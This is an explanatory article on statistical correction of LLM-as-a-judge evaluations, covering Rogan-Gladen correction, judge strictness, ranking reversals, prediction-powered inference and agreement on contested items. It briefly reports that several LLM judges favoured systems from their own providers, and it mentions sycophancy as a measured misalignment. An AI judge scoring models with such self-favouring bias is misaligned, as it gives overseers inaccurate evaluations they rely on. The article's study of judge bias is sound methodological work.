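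### Correcting the violation rate

Let v be the true violation rate, r the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of compliant responses that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is rv + f(1 − v). Solving for v gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

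v = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

For Judge P, this is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate.

False flags matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one compliant item in 1,000 will give an estimate of about 0.19%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates this share for its own policies. Pinterest normally leaves its estimates uncorrected, but it corrects them for labelling errors once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the estimate. In the example above, the false-flag rate is more than half of the estimate.

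A judge that misses most violations has the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transaction agents, found that its judge caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of turns, correcting for the missed defects suggests that the true rate could be about 50%. The paper offers this only as an illustration, because a judge may catch a different share of individual defective turns than of defect patterns. When the judge reported no defects, the correction could not raise the estimate above zero.

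The correction depends on r and f, which researchers have to estimate from human labels. A random validation set of 200 responses like these would contain about 190 compliant ones, too few to estimate f precisely. The corrected violation rate would be 8.2% if f were estimated at 2%, and 1.5% if f were estimated at 8%. Neither estimate would be unusual when the true value of f is 5%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes uncertainty about its judge's error rates in its intervals. The judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On the validation set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew both error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected rate each time. This step is necessary because three errors in 94 pairs are compatible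 with a true error rate from about 1% to 9%.

Rare violations also make r hard to estimate, since the validation set of 200 would contain only about ten. To address this, Pinterest samples more heavily from content that another model scores as risky, then reweights the results. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

More labels would shrink these errors, but they would not settle what counts as a violation. Suppose 20 of Judge P's false flags are responses on which three raters split two to one for "compliant". If researchers count these as violations because one rater objected, there are 70 violations, r rises to 93%, f falls to 3%, and the corrected rate becomes 7% instead of 5%. Each rate is correct for the labels used to calculate it. Dobi and colleagues report that content their labeller wrongly flags is typically borderline,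 so f can depend heavily on how raters classify borderline content. When raters disagree, researchers can publish the corrected rate under each rule for combining the labels.

### A judge that is stricter than its raters

A judge can agree with people on most items and still make nearly all of its errors in the same direction. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked language models for advice about social situations in 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a gift at once. Two LLM judges then decided whether each answer fitted the country's documented norm. This task is close to judging policy adherence, because the judges and the human annotators had the norm in writing.

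Three annotators provided 105 labels for 65 of the answers. The two judges agreed with 85.7% and 86.7% of these labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. The judges were stricter than the annotators in 13 of 15 disagreements and 12 of 14, which is enough to show the direction of the difference but not to measure its strength. The annotators found that an answer fitted the norm 59.0% of the time, compared with 48.6% and 49.5% for the judges.

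Arif and colleagues reasonably conclude that their published rates are conservative, but this doesn't hold for every comparison in the study. For example, they find that models choose the documented behaviour from two options more often than they recommend it in free text. The strict judges scored only the free text, while the choices were scored against an answer key, so the judges' strictness widens the gap.

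| Model, told only the country | Correct choice | Free text fits the norm, by the judges | Free text, roughly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 58.2% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 63.2% | 78% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 74.5% | 93% |

The last column applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates calculated from the published percentages. By these figures, the judges accept about 80% of the answers that annotators accept, and about 5% of the others. The correction removes most of the gap for two models and reverses it for the third. Agreement of 86% therefore wasn't high enough to establish a gap of 13 to 21 points, though the correction doesn't prove that the gap is absent, because there are so few labels and the answers come from several experimental conditions mixed together.

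### When the bias cancels between models

A strict judge can still rank models correctly if it is equally strict with all of them, but the order can change if its error rates differ by model. Suppose Judge P scores a second model that breaks the policy 8% of the time but writes in a plainer style, and the judge wrongly flags only 1% of its compliant responses. The measured violation rate is then 8.1% for this model and 9.3% for the first model, whose true rate is 5%, so the worse model looks better.

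Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers. One had a J of 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made that judge's comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference in J, with an interval, before using one set of error rates for both.

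When a judge's errors cancel out, a ranking requires little agreement on single items. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges choose between the answers in 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. The answers came from nine AI systems, which form 36 possible pairings.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Pairs of systems in a different order from the voters' ranking |
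|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

(The counts in the last column follow from the published rank correlations, which run from 0.17 to 0.89.)

Haiku's ranking was almost the same as the voters' despite a kappa of 0.27, which would look far too low in most validation studies. This is partly because each answer pair had only one person's vote, and noise in single votes averages out over many pairs. Kappa was also lower because the judges could declare a tie, while the study kept only votes with a winner.

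Collecting more verdicts helps only if the judge isn't biased towards particular systems. With 25 verdicts per pair of systems, Haiku reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs where they had a clear favourite. Opus failed on eight of those pairs even with the largest samples Han and Kim could test. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own providers more than the voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. These preferences are better evidence of bias than the rank correlations, because a ranking of nine systems can't by itself distinguish such biases from random error.

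Agreement between judges can't replace human labels for ranking models, just as it can't for single verdicts. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, although their kappas on single items were only 0.53 to 0.64. People might still have ranked the models differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports two judges that put eight models in exactly the same order. It also compared judges with human labels and found kappas above 0.88 on dangerous and abusive content but only 0.61 on sycophancy. A ranking by sycophancy therefore needs to be validated separately from the overall ranking.

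### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines many judge labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For a violation rate, it works like this:

1. The judge labels every response.
2. Researchers pick some of the responses at random, and people label those.
3. On this sample, researchers compare the judge's violation rate with its rate over all responses.
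4. They adjust the human violation rate in the sample by part of that difference.
5. They calculate a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both sets of labels.

The estimate is:

human rate in sample + w × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

The weight w ranges from 0, where the judge has no influence, to 1, where the estimate is the judge's overall rate plus the average difference between human and judge labels. A later version, PPI++, sets w from the data and makes it higher when the judge's labels track the human labels well.

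Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 responses and find violations in 6%. Judge P flags 11% of the same 100 but 9.25% of the full set, which suggests that the sample has a higher share of violations than the full set. The best weight for this judge is about 0.48, so the estimate is 6 + 0.48 × (9.25 − 11), or 5.2%. Judge P's tendency to flag too much cancels out because it affects both rates equally.

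Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a free software package called evalstats that applies PPI to common statistical tests. The paper measures what a judge is worth in human labels:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the number of judge labels, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge labels. Judge P's ρ² is 0.41, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels are about as informative as 158 human labels alone. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which for binary labels corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of roughly 0.43, the judge adds so little that researchers should analyse the human labels alone. Arawjo also recommends using at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition and refining the judge's prompt on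 separate data.

These thresholds only concern whether a judge saves labour. Arawjo still requires the correction, however high the agreement is. In simulations with biased judges, tests on uncorrected scores often found differences between conditions that did not exist. For ordered scores, this happened most at weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random noise. For binary labels, false findings became less common as kappa rose, but in one case they still occurred about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, where 5% would be normal. Unbiased judges did not cause this problem, but an agreement score doesn't show whether a judge is biased, so it makes sense to require the correction for every judge.

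Arawjo also shows the problem with real data from 860 student essays on four topics. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores. The uncorrected judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Neither the human scores for all 860 essays (p = 0.47) nor the corrected analysis (p = 0.31) showed a significant difference. The judges had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

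PPI moves an estimate towards what the human labels would have shown, so it reproduces their errors. Suppose the people who label Judge P's sample miss a tenth of the violations and wrongly flag 2% of the compliant responses. Human labels for all 1,000 responses would then give a rate of 6.4%, and PPI would move the estimate towards that figure instead of the true 5%. The confidence interval would not account for this error. Guerdan and colleagues raise the same objection to labels from raters who had to choose one answer when they found two reasonable.

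Arawjo accepts that PPI can't create agreement among people, and recommends combining human and LLM labels only where people would reach "substantial" agreement, and having people label everything otherwise. That advice would rule out the method for many ethical items, including the chatbot safety ratings, where agreement among human raters had an alpha of 0.20. The method suits policy-adherence items better, as long as the labellers apply the policy carefully.

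PPI also can't help with blocking, because it corrects an average and leaves each verdict unchanged. Judge P would still block the same 47.5 compliant responses. Pinterest uses its LLM labels only to measure rates and takes no action against content or users based on them.

### Unanimous and contested items

The mix of clear and contested items in a validation set also affects agreement, which is why Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each kind. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a dataset in which five annotators rated each of thousands of possible next turns in a dialogue. Their average kappa was 0.33, and they were unanimous on only about 25% of items. The table shows how often two versions of an LLM judge matched the most common human answer.

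| Annotators who gave the most common answer | Yes-or-no judge | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| All 5 | 93% | 63% |

The yes-or-no judge would match people on 80% to 83% of the whole set if they were unanimous on a quarter of the items, and on about 90% if they were unanimous on three quarters, even though the judge itself would be no better. The judge scoring from 1 to 5 gave a different score from the annotators on 37% of the items where all five agreed. The annotators were rating dialogue quality, so these percentages may not carry over to normative items, but agreement will still depend on the share of unanimous items.

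Which row matters depends on how the judge is used. A company that blocks outputs should look first at unanimous violations, because every rater would count passing one as an error. When the judge is used to estimate a violation rate, the contested items can move the estimate from 5% to 7%. When it is used to rank models, a judge that flags every contested response will penalise a model whose responses are often borderline, and may rank it below a model that commits more violations.

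It also helps to report what kind of disagreement occurred on contested items. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) groups its questions by whether three annotators split 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1. For most models, the most common mismatch was that a person took a side and the model chose the uncertain option. Such a model would rarely block the wrong response, but someone else would have to make many of the decisions.

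Dividing a validation set in this way leaves fewer items in each group, so each figure needs its own confidence interval. If 25 of 100 items are unanimous and the judge matches people on 23 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 98%. Several labels for the same item aren't independent evidence, so the 105 labels in the study of cultural norms carry less information than labels for 105 different answers would. An interval of five points either side of 93% requires about 100 unanimous items. If one in four items is unanimous, as in UPHELD, researchers would have to collect labels for about 400 items.
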